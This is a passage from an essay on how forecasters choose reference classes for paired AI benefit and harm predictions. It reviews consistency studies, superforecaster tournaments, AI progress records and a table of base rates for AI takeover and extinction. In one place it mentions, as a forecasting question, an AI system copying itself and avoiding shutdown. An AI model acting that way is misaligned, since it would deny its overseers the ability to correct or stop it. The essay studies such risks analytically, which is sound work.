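The best evidence on whether consistent forecasters are more accurate comes from language models, because researchers can ask them thousands of related questions. Paleka and colleagues compared the consistency of forecasters built on 2024 models with their accuracy on events from summer 2024. More consistent forecasters were more accurate, with a correlation above 0.9 for some consistency checks, including the rule for conditional probabilities. Other checks correlated only weakly with accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar found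 a similar pattern across 15 models, whose rankings on coherence and accuracy nearly matched (a rank correlation of 0.91).

Paleka and colleagues built a forecasting system that adjusted its answers until they passed particular consistency checks. It did better on those checks but not on others, and its forecasts got no more accurate.

Yuan and colleagues had more success by using the reasoning behind each forecast. They trained a smaller model to reconcile forecasts from GPT-5.1, a 2025 model, after reading the reasoning for each. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, fell by 9.3 percent (lower is better), and inconsistencies fell by more than 80 percent. Without the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7 percent. A language model without that training removed every inconsistency but made the score 4 percent worse.

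These questions resolved within months, and nobody knows whether the pattern holds for forecasts about mid-century. But the result makes sense. Suppose a forecaster has given a benefit a probability of 50 percent and the capability it needs 2 percent. She could make them coherent by setting both to 26 percent, but she would have no reason to believe that either probability is 26 percent. She would do better to work out which of her original estimates she had thought about properly.

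### The case for a single class

One argument for using the same reference class to forecast both benefits and harms is that it limits motivated reasoning. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, describes considerable evidence that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, although there are limits to how far they can go. This can easily happen when choosing a reference class, because so many choices look respectable. With six plausible classes, a forecaster who must use the same class for both can produce six paired forecasts. If she can choose separately for benefits and harms, she can produce 36, including one that combines the most optimistic forecast of benefits with the mildest forecast of harms.

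A deeper argument is that benefits and dangers can come from the same knowledge. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) makes this argument about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost any intellectual task. His main example is quantum mechanics, which helped produce semiconductors, new materials and much of modern biology and medicine, but also nuclear weapons. Nielsen argues that nobody could have had the benefits without the weapons, and that any system good enough at finding useful truths will also find dangerous ones.

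*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes a 1955 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the atomic bomb. Von Neumann thought that nobody could ever "separate the lions from the lambs", because harmful techniques are so close to useful ones. He added that the more useful a technique could be, the more it could destabilise the world.

If this is right, a forecaster can't count the transistor as a precedent for AI and leave out the atomic bomb. Her reasons for being confident that AI will discover new medicines should also make her confident that it could discover new poisons.

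The dual-use argument is a strong reason to use the same P(C), and a good reason to look at both the benefits and the harms in the same history. It gives much less information about P(B given C) and P(H given C). Quantum mechanics made both transistors and nuclear weapons possible, but the frequencies of these outcomes are very different. Almost every household has transistors, while armies have used nuclear weapons in only one war. This is consistent with Nielsen's view that simple offensive technologies can be very hard to defend against and that nothing requires attack and defence to be symmetrical.

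Requiring a single class also gives only limited protection against wishful thinking, because people can still choose the class that suits their view. An enthusiast can choose antibiotics for both questions, and a pessimist can choose chemical weapons. The rule would also forbid the doctor's two sets of drugs, which is a serious drawback.

### Different causes, different classes

The doctor's practice suggests the best argument for using two classes. Before a new cure reaches patients, someone has to find the compound, show in trials that it works, get approval, manufacture it, and persuade health systems to pay for it. If each of these five stages has an 80 percent chance of success given that the earlier ones succeeded, the cure reaches patients 33 percent of the time. A harm may need only one of many attempts to succeed. If there are 20 independent ways for something to go badly wrong,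 each with a 1 percent chance, the chance of at least one happening is 18 percent.

Past drugs are a sensible reference class for the first calculation because their record includes delays in trials and adoption. They are a poor class for the second, for which a forecaster might look at accidents and attacks, where one group or one fault can be enough to cause harm.

Nielsen gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult founded in 1987. By the mid-1990s it had more than 10,000 recruits, some with scientific training, and its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. According to one historian, police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult didn't need a regulator to approve its chemistry or customers to adopt it.

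But the same case shows that large-scale harm can be difficult to cause. The cult's plan also depended on a series of steps, because it needed recruits, money, laboratories and a way to spread the gas. The plan mostly failed, and the attacks killed dozens of people rather than millions. Meanwhile, there can be many independent routes to a benefit. If 20 laboratories look for a cure, one success may be enough, because everyone else can copy it.

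The claim that benefits need everything to go right while harms need only one thing to go wrong is true for some pairs of outcomes but not others. A forecaster who uses it has to show which steps the benefit needs that the harm doesn't.

A forecaster also has to apply each obstacle to both benefits and harms. A common reason to expect slow benefits is that science depends on things other than intelligence, such as observations that take years to collect. Nielsen takes this seriously, though he expects superintelligence to remove many of today's bottlenecks and run into new ones. Designing a weapon from a new pathogen would also require experiments, so if slow experiments delay a cure, they delay at least some weapons too. The only delays specific to the cure are clinical trials and adoption.

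Choosing a reference class for safeguards needs the same care. Nielsen accepts that people have usually fixed the problems of new technology as they arose. He mentions asbestos, leaded petrol and climate change as hard cases, but says that for each of them there are thousands of innovations whose early problems institutions largely overcame. That large class has a fairly reassuring record, but he doubts the pattern will hold for superintelligence over the medium term, because dangerous capabilities may arrive faster than institutions can respond. This is the right sort of reason for leaving a class, because it is about a difference in how the harm would come about. Others could challenge it by measuring how quickly institutions have responded in the past, or by arguing that the same AI will speed up the defence.

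### If no class is privileged

A sceptic may reply that the appeal to good reasons has no basis. The essay *Multitudinous outside views* points out that there is no single outside view, because a forecaster has to decide which events are similar before she can count them. If that decision is subjective, the outside view depends on an inside view. According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, statistics cannot solve the reference class problem for an individual case either.

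On this view, asking for a causal reason only replaces one disagreement with another, because people disagree about causes at least as much as about which cases are similar. A forecaster with a good record may also choose classes well without being able to explain how, just as an experienced doctor may notice that a patient looks ill before she knows why. Requiring reasons might only make the forecaster choose classes that are easy to defend.

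The sceptic is right that no class is privileged in advance, but some classes are still better than others. A class defined by its outcome, such as "scares that came to nothing", can't be evidence about that outcome under anyone's view of causes. When several decent classes are left, comparing them is better than picking one. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference class forecasting an origin story from Daniel Kahneman* (2023), Kahneman was asked how to choose. He guessed that Flyvbjerg would say to take several classes and look at the statistics of each. If they roughly agree, the answer is probably about right, and if they don't, the forecaster has more thinking to do.

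A forecaster who uses one reference class only for benefits and another only for harms won't find out if the two contradict each other, because she never checks what the first implies about harms or what the second implies about benefits.

A good record is a stronger reason to trust a forecaster's unexplained choices, but only on the kind of question where she earned it. Someone who has been right about elections for ten years has shown that her choices work for elections. Nobody has such a record yet for transformative AI, so readers can judge her choices there only by the reasons she gives.

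Most importantly, even if the sceptic were right about everything else, freedom to choose a class would not let a forecaster give P(C) two values at once. Whether AI reaches a given ability by a given date is one event. It can belong to many reference classes, and she may choose any single probability for it. The bettor made 48p from the first forecaster without needing a theory about which classes are best.

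### A rule for paired forecasts

The middle position therefore holds, with one addition. A forecaster may use different classes for a benefit and a harm if she names a difference in how the two come about that justifies the change. But she must use the same capability assumptions for both when the forecasts concern the same level of ability and the same date.

A causal difference counts only if it identifies a step that would happen on the way to the benefit but not on the way to the harm. "The cure needs five years of trials and the attack does not" meets this standard. Past drugs and past attacks can show how much that step matters, and a person with the opposite hopes for AI could check it and get the same answer. "AI is a tool" and "AI is a new species" identify no such step. The doctor's two forecasts easily meet the standard because whether a drug works depends on the disease, whether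 it damages the liver depends partly on its chemistry, and both forecasts assume that the same patient takes the same dose.

The first forecaster can keep both her 50 percent and her 1 percent estimates only if she can argue that AI able to transform the economy would be safe at least 98 percent of the time. Some false alarms might support that argument, such as the year 2000 computer problem, where programmers at least dealt with a real fault in a technology that worked by repairing many systems in advance. Warnings about machines that never worked don't help her, because she has already assumed that AI will work.

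The second forecaster can keep his estimates of 40 percent and 5 percent if the catastrophe would prevent the benefit, but he can't cite overhyped inventions as his reason. Those inventions disappointed because they couldn't do what people hoped, and he expects AI to be far more capable.

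## How skilled forecasters choose classes, and how they have done on AI

Most people who predict world affairs never find out how accurate they are. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a tournament that scored forecasters on hundreds of questions. A team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers won. Tetlock calls the people with the best records superforecasters. Their records come mostly from political and economic questions that resolved within about a year, and their habits are the best evidence we have on how to use reference classes well.

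Tetlock advises forecasters to start from a base rate, try several reference classes, adjust for the details of the case and update as news arrives. Suppose a forecaster is estimating the chance that a country's finance minister will leave office within a year. In this invented example, 30 percent of the country's finance ministers left in a typical year, but 50 percent did under coalition governments like the present one. The forecaster thinks this coalition is steadier than most, so she starts at 40 percent. She then lowers her estimate to 35 percent because the minister is an old friend of the prime minister.

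A month later, a newspaper reports that the minister hid income from the tax authorities. If such reports are three times as common about ministers who go on to leave as about those who stay, she multiplies the odds by three, following Bayes' rule. Odds of 35 to 65, or 0.54, become 1.62, a probability of 62 percent. She used judgment at every step, including the choice of classes, but a colleague who disagrees can see which step to dispute.

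### What the training achieved

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, tested whether people can learn these habits. In four yearly tournaments, they randomly assigned some forecasters to a course on base rates, updating, averaging and common biases. The course took less than an hour, and forecasters who took it had Brier scores 6 to 11 percent better than those who didn't. Later versions included a ten-item checklist beginning with "comparison class", another name for a reference class. Forecasters who reported using that item more often were more accurate.

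That is a good result for an hour's training, but nobody knows how much of it came from reference classes. Chang and colleagues left the question of which parts of the course helped to future work. In the first year, they also gave some forecasters a different course, on building scenarios and challenging assumptions. Collins reports in *Better forecasting* that both courses improved accuracy by around 10 percent. Perhaps any exercise that makes people think harder about a question would have improved accuracy somewhat.

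The evidence on the checklist also depended on forecasters remembering what they had done. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) instead examined what forecasters had written. When asked whether North Korea would test a longer-range missile in the summer of 2019, one forecaster speculated that Kim Jong Un felt ignored, while another noted that the last such launch was in 2017. The researchers trained a program to recognise the use of comparison classes, as in the second answer, from words such as "last", "past" and "average". Top forecasters used comparison classes more often and did more to weigh conflicting arguments.

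The program estimates whether a forecaster mentioned a comparison class, but not whether she chose a good one. Its results therefore support looking for base rates but don't help much when two classes conflict.

The questions were also very different from questions about transformative AI. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, most questions in the 2011–2015 tournament were about events between a month and a year ahead, and the organisers picked questions for which a sensible forecast would be between 10 and 90 percent. In a 2019 tournament that Karvetski and colleagues analysed, 279 of the 399 questions were about politics and only 15 were about technology, including one on whether Telecom Italia would announce a deal with another company.

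### Telling language models to use base rates

Language models allow a more direct test, because researchers can change one instruction and ask the same questions again. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave four 2024 models 100 questions that resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. A control prompt asked only for a probability. Another 37 prompts each made a change, such as telling the model to find the historical frequency of similar events before considering the details.

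The table shows the average change in Brier score compared with the control, so a negative number is an improvement. The main analysis accounted for differences in question difficulty and model ability, while the simpler one did not. An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many prompts.

| Instruction | Main analysis | Simpler analysis |
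|---|---|---|
| Say how many of 100 similar cases would have the outcome | −0.014 | −0.019* |
| Start from the base rate, then adjust | −0.011 | −0.016* |
| Use several reference classes | −0.004 | −0.009 |
| Reason in a Bayesian way | +0.030* | +0.025* |
| Propose, evaluate and select answers | +0.033* | +0.028* |

The models' average scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, while answering 50 percent to everything would have scored 0.25. Starting from a base rate may have improved the score by about 5 percent, but Bayesian reasoning worsened it by about 14 percent.

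The result for Bayesian reasoning is surprising, since Bayes' rule is correct. The instruction may have made the models overconfident, as their answers were on average 20 percentage points from 50 percent, compared with 13 for the control. But telling them to reason step by step also made their answers more extreme, without hurting accuracy. Or the models may have made up the numbers that Bayes' rule needs. In the minister example, a forecaster who made up the factor of three would get a precise answer based on a guess.

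In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues combined prompts and added two early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Combining the base-rate instruction with step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. The only prompt that did was one that superforecasters had written, which told the model to think of related statements and give the odds of the event if each were true. It made the score 0.023 worse.

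This is weak evidence about people and about newer AI systems that search for data. Still, like the training studies, it suggests that base rates probably help a little. Using several classes did not measurably improve accuracy, but it can be worthwhile because it can show that the classes disagree.

### What people call the outside view

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, once urged people to use the outside view far more. He later concluded that the term was doing more harm than good among people who discuss AI. He had heard them use it for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, blending several methods by intuition, and dismissing ideas that sounded like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved reference classes. His lists of outside views and inside views both included the same model of when powerful AI will arrive.

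Kokotajlo objects that the evidence for the outside view is about reference classes, so someone who rejects an idea because it sounds weird can't cite that evidence. He wants people to stop using the term "outside view" and name the method they are using.

Yudkowsky replied that people would call whatever they were doing "reference class forecasting" instead. He would reserve that name for cases as alike as balls from one barrel, and call the rest analogy. Another commenter thought the difference was one of degree, because treating next year as similar to the last ten is also a judgment. A third had rarely found the term "outside view" confusing and was more bothered by people who say "the" outside view, as if there were only one. This commenter also suspected that people who gave up bad outside views would often replace them with worse inside views.

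That last worry is reasonable, but Kokotajlo's advice doesn't require anyone to give up a method. Naming the method is especially useful for paired forecasts. The first of the two invented forecasters could say that she takes the outside view of both wealth and catastrophe. If she had to name her methods, she might find that she expects wealth because of an analogy with electricity and dismisses catastrophe because it sounds like a film plot.

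### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting and includes Tetlock, brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over several months, they forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Neither group persuaded the other much.

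Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to results that AI later achieved.

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
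| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The forecasters who underestimated AI progress overestimated progress in two green technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups' forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air were also at least 30 times too high. "New technology" would have been a poor reference class for correcting these forecasts, because those for AI and green technology needed correcting in opposite directions.

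Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. As individuals, neither group beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to questions about unlikely events that did not happen and quantities that changed slowly.

Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, points out that always predicting no change can look like a better rule than it is. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2 percent chance of happening each year. After 49 years without one, a forecaster who said 2 percent every year has a total squared error of 0.02, while one who said zero has an error of zero. If the catastrophe comes in year 50, the totals become 0.98 and 1, and the better forecaster moves slightly ahead for the first time.

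So a good forecasting score in years without a disaster is weak evidence that someone can predict a rare one. Consistent with this, the institute found almost no correlation in the tournament data between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risks, so those scores can't be used to choose between the estimates of 3 percent and 0.38 percent.

### Twenty-two people who disagreed about catastrophe

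The institute then tried to find out why the groups disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people sceptical about the risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 AI experts worried about it (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The participants read, talked and wrote forecasts over eight weeks in 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

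The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a permanent collapse, rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, but even that change had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention after the release of GPT-4.

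Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. Different forecasts for this decade explained little of it. One of the most useful short-term questions was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. AI's near-term economic effects and progress on many capabilities mattered less than people might expect.

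The groups also nearly agreed on how likely powerful AI is. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median worried forecaster gave 88 percent. If a catastrophe needs AI of that level, we can treat each group's medians as one person's forecasts and, as before, divide the chance of catastrophe by the chance of such AI. The implied chance of a catastrophe once such AI exists is 0.13 percent for the sceptics and 23 percent for the worried group.

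However, the groups disagreed about even more powerful systems. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Some sceptics thought that physical abilities would matter too, and that people would still be needed for a long tail of tasks. Using a single assumption about AI capabilities would hide this disagreement.

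The groups also used different reference classes. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents when humans arrived. The groups disagreed much less about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in that period, and the worried group gave 40 percent.

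The groups were small, and the organisers picked people who disagreed, so these medians don't represent superforecasters or AI experts in general. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested some of the worried experts. Selection affects the superforecasters' median too. Sempere notes that his forecasting group, Samotsvety, expects more transformative change from AI than the forecasters the institute chose.

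### The record since 2025

AI has repeatedly improved faster than forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. Todd expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. His forecasts were higher than those of most participants in LEAP, the forecasting panel he had joined, but AI reached 94 percent by September 2026.

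Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies reached $100 billion by July.

Forecasts about original mathematics were less accurate. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

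Forecasts of wider economic effects were more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and it hasn't had one. This is consistent with the surprise about revenue, because $100 billion is about a thousandth of the world's annual output.

Todd traces his errors partly to his choice of trend. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Cotra (2026) describes a similar problem in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026, the best model could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person five hours. The long-run trend implied that this task length would reach a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised her forecast to 24 in case the recent trend was faster.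 By early March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours, and she already thought her forecast was much too low.

Choosing between a long trend and a recent one is a reference class problem, and in this case both forecasters chose a compromise that turned out to be wrong.

Todd also underestimated how much steady growth would raise low scores. A benchmark score that rises from 2 to 4 percent has doubled, and two more doublings would bring it to 16 percent. Someone who expected two more points over each of the same periods would forecast only 8 percent. Kahneman and Tversky's advice to forecast a different quantity when the obvious one is hard to compare across cases would have helped, because past doublings were a better guide than past gains in points.

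Todd's title is a bit too strong, though. A survey's median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The survey's forecasts were also fairly close on most of the other benchmarks, but were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test.

A few people expected too much. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a scenario in which AI progress speeds up dramatically. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 percent of the scenario's speed, a figure later raised to 75 percent. By November, however, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues thought that AI was speeding up AI research about five months earlier than in the scenario, which surprised even the most bullish of them (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

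### Why AI may be harder to forecast

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because techniques that work in other fields seem to fail for AI. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium problem that year.

Sempere had suggested a reason in 2023, which was that forecasters may have adapted to a period of fairly slow technological progress, as start-ups adapted to low interest rates. In most political questions, next year looks much like last year, so forecasters who start by assuming that little will change score well. The same assumption hurts their scores when a quantity doubles several times before the question resolves.

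But some of the experts Alexander consulted don't think there is a problem. The failures are also less independent than they look. Someone who misjudged the pace of progress in 2025 would probably have been wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue together. Ten such misses may come from a single mistake, which a forecaster can correct. Todd says he had corrected his mistake by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

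### AI systems as forecasters

Alexander also reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. These systems usually combine a language model with software that guides its research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares such systems on the benchmark from which Schoenegger and colleagues took their questions. In July 2026, several were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If parity is real, AI again progressed faster than forecasters expected. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster had expected AI to pass this benchmark by 2028, and the median expert by 2030.

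*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim. It objects that the human scores date from 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated. It adds that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it could see, so the model may have been copying them. *The copier line* reports that, on questions from prediction markets, 437 of 527 benchmark entries scored significantly worse than they would have by copying the market price.

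The objection about old scores is fair, but it does not apply to live contests. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete against people. He works with a company that makes such systems, but anyone can check the rankings.

About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. AI systems have had trouble with both parts of a paired forecast: the chance of a capability, which is a forecast of AI progress, and the chance of a benefit or harm given that capability, which is a conditional forecast.

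Even a good conditional forecast may not answer the question people care about. Alexander's example is whether the economy will do badly if the Democrats win an election. The answer may be yes only because a bad economy helped them win. Similarly, a catastrophe may be more likely if powerful AI arrives by 2030 partly because such an early arrival would mean companies had raced and cut corners. The forecast would then overstate how much of the danger comes from the capability itself.

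To study this, the institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. They can't do that with the real economy, but they can at least use the game to test whether AI systems distinguish the two questions.

### What faster progress changes

Forecasters who underestimated AI gave capabilities too low a probability or expected them too late. Correcting that error raises the forecast for every benefit and harm that needs the capability, and in the same proportion if nothing else changes. Citing the Olympiad result as a reason to expect only more catastrophes, or only more cures, applies the correction inconsistently.

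The correction is tiny for the sceptics in the 2023 project. They already gave powerful AI a 90 percent chance of arriving by 2100, so being certain of it would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.12 percent to 0.13. An earlier arrival would also leave more time for a catastrophe before 2100. If they had expected such AI in 2070 and it came in 2030, the period of risk would grow from 30 years to 70, but with the same small risk each year, the total would still be only about 0.3 percent. To get near the worried group's 20 percent, they would have to change their minds about what powerful AI does once it exists.

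There is much less evidence about that, and it favours neither side. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a scenario for 2026 that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that chatbots would turn into assistants and agents, and that companies would earn enough to pay for training runs costing $100 million. But the surge of AI propaganda he expected was smaller than he feared, and he now thinks he was probably wrong that AI persuasion would change people's politics. His forecasts of capabilities were excellent, but his forecasts of these harms were less accurate.

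AI's small effects on GDP so far give some support to reference classes in which useful technologies take years to spread through the economy, but they don't prove the optimists or the sceptics right. A forecaster who uses such a class for growth should also use it for harms that depend on wide adoption, such as mass unemployment, but not for a cyberattack, which can happen without wide adoption.

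## Building one table of precedents for benefits and harms

A forecaster who wants to use precedents fairly can put them all in one table, with one column for benefits and one for harms. The procedure has four steps.

1. Fix the outcomes and the horizon. Say how large a benefit and how large a harm would count, for whom, and by when. "The typical household is twice as rich 50 years after AI reaches a stated ability" is precise enough to look for in the past, but "AI goes well" is not.
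2. List candidate classes, including the ones that people with the opposite view would choose.
3. Write a membership rule for each class that someone could apply without knowing how any case turned out.
4. Fill both columns for every class, using the same members for each. Where a figure is missing, mark whether anyone could find it.

In *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, Steinhardt does the first step well for harms. He counts an event as a catastrophe only if it killed at least 1 percent of the world's people within a decade. Eleven events since 1500 qualify, which is a rate of about 2 percent a year, and events that kill 10 percent are about ten times rarer. All eleven were epidemics, wars or famines, and by his count no technology has directly caused one. But he doesn't list benefits, and a list of catastrophes can only give a rate per year, not the share of technologies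 that cause one.

### A table for superhuman AI

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) is the fullest public attempt at such a table. Freitas-Groff collected dozens of base rates for what might follow the arrival of superhuman AI and sorted them into six classes. He scored each class on human extinction, the share of resources AI would control, or both. For past inventions, he used the chance of transforming the world instead of a share of resources. These are his weighted averages for the first 50 years, with the lowest and highest estimates in brackets.

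| Class | Extinction | Control or transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | 6.69% (0 to 67%) | 5.99% (near 0 to 50%) |
| Past inventions | 3.94% (0.61 to 6.33%) | 13.67% (1.25 to 17.8%) |
| Product defects | 2.29% (near 0 to 58.5%) | – |
| AI systems to date | 0.07% (0 to 0.10%) | 30.5% (34.3 to 69.3%) |
| Known extinction risks | 0.005% (0 to 0.056%) | – |
| States and corporations | – | 20% (4.7 to 50%) |

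Some of these numbers contain errors. The 30.5 percent average for AI systems is below the lowest estimate in its own range, and the report gives 8.24 percent for species extinction in the body but 6.69 percent in the summary. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and doesn't want readers to treat it as definitive.

The right-hand column does not measure benefits, because an AI that controls half of all resources or an invention that transforms the world could leave people much better off or much worse off. Even the rows with two figures therefore have no figure for benefits.

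Freitas-Groff presents his overall results as probabilities for 2070, but the reference classes describe what happens once superhuman AI exists. In the earlier notation, they are used to estimate P(H given C). A forecaster who wants a probability for 2070 has to multiply that estimate by her P(C) and adjust for how long the AI would have existed by then, since AI arriving in 2050 would have had only 20 years to have an effect.

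### The case for and against each class

The highest extinction figures come from what humans did to other animals. About half of all very large animal species (megafauna) died out after people arrived. Freitas-Groff also divides that figure by eight, because there are eight species of great ape and he knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven. This gives about 6 percent. Dividing by all 450 primate species gives 0.1 percent.

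Whether to divide the class depends on why humans were so destructive. If what matters is being more intelligent than the species around them, the other apes belong in the class, and most of its members did no harm. If humans crossed some threshold that no other ape did, the class has one member and we can learn little from the other apes. A lead in intelligence does not always give one species control over another. Freitas-Groff cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled their fate.

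Humans seem to have wiped out 62 to 80 percent of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11 to 26 percent in Africa and Eurasia. Steinhardt adds that a changing climate contributed, and that new predators rarely eliminate their prey unless the prey has no evolved defences and the predator has other food. A forecaster who uses these animal precedents should say what would correspond to these conditions in the case of AI.

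States and corporations are a natural comparison because they combine many minds and can do things that no individual can. But they consist of people, so it is hard to say which resources belong to the group rather than its members. Freitas-Groff's measures include governments' share of the world's assets (9.4 percent) and the share of people who are citizens of some state (99.9 percent). Those are very different kinds of control, so their average isn't a meaningful measure of control.

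The known extinction risks include asteroids, exploding stars and biological attacks. Freitas-Groff includes them because the case that AI could kill everyone also rests mostly on argument, and because extinction is hard to cause by any route. He expects the resulting figures to be too low for AI because a system pursuing a goal, unlike an asteroid, might seek out survivors. The natural risks may also be larger than they look, because people could only have evolved on a planet where natural catastrophes of that size were rare.

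AI systems to date would be the obvious reference class if they had a longer record. Freitas-Groff tried to extrapolate from a few dozen fatal incidents at most to eight billion deaths. None of his statistical curves fitted the data, and he rightly calls the result uninformative. The class also goes out of date quickly, because the systems in his 2023 data were far weaker than today's. His economic figures extrapolate from estimates of how much work machines could do, not from how much richer people became.

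There is plenty of data on product defects, but no agreement on which outcome to measure. Manufacturers recalled 58.5 percent of car models within 50 years, while the chance of dying from recalled meat is about one in five billion. Both numbers are in the same row because Freitas-Groff did not settle how bad a defect has to be to count. Recalls also become more common when a society cares more about safety, so a high recall rate does not necessarily mean that products are more dangerous.

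### The choice hidden in the inventions class

AI most clearly belongs to the class of past inventions, which is also the only class where Freitas-Groff gives a probability in both columns. But the two probabilities are based on different sets of inventions. For extinction, he picked inventions from a historical timeline if he could construct a story about them causing catastrophe. For transformation, he used both inventions for which he could construct a story about changing the world and historic inventions in general. The transformation rates were 17.8 percent for the inventions with such a story and 1.25 percent for inventions in general, and his average of 13.67 percent gives the first rate three times the weight of the second.

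Choosing precedents by their later success inflates the benefit column. In a hypothetical example, inventors promise that 200 machines will change the world, 40 of them become famous, and four of the famous ones change it. Those four are 2 percent of all the machines but 10 percent of the famous ones. A timeline of historic inventions contains only the famous ones, so anyone who uses it to forecast AI's benefits has already assumed that AI will be a success.

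Choosing precedents because people feared them can bias the harm column in either direction. If people tend to fear the right things, feared inventions will be more dangerous than average. But fear also lowers the rate of harm by leading people to take precautions, as programmers did before the year 2000. A list of feared inventions also leaves out those that did damage because nobody worried about them early enough, such as asbestos and leaded petrol. These did not threaten extinction, but they are relevant to forecasts of any smaller harm.

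Some lists choose cases because they caused harm. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* pairs thirteen ways that superintelligence could go wrong with cases where a similar pattern has already caused serious harm. The pairs show that such failures can happen, but not how often they do.

People can also introduce the bias after choosing the members. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* starts from a list of five great technological changes, including writing and iron, that its author got from ChatGPT. When the author asked about their near-term effects, the answer left out the negatives. The author then asked whether there was a plausible case that each had been bad for most people affected, and got one. The author discloses all this in the essay and admits to having had the conclusion before looking for the evidence. Someone who asked the opposite leading question could probably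 fill the benefit column just as easily.

A better rule would include every invention that major newspapers of the time expected to change most people's lives, for better or worse, within ten years of the first working version. Researchers would then score each one for both benefits and harms. That would take months of archival research, but two people who disagree about AI could do it together.

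### What a count of zero shows

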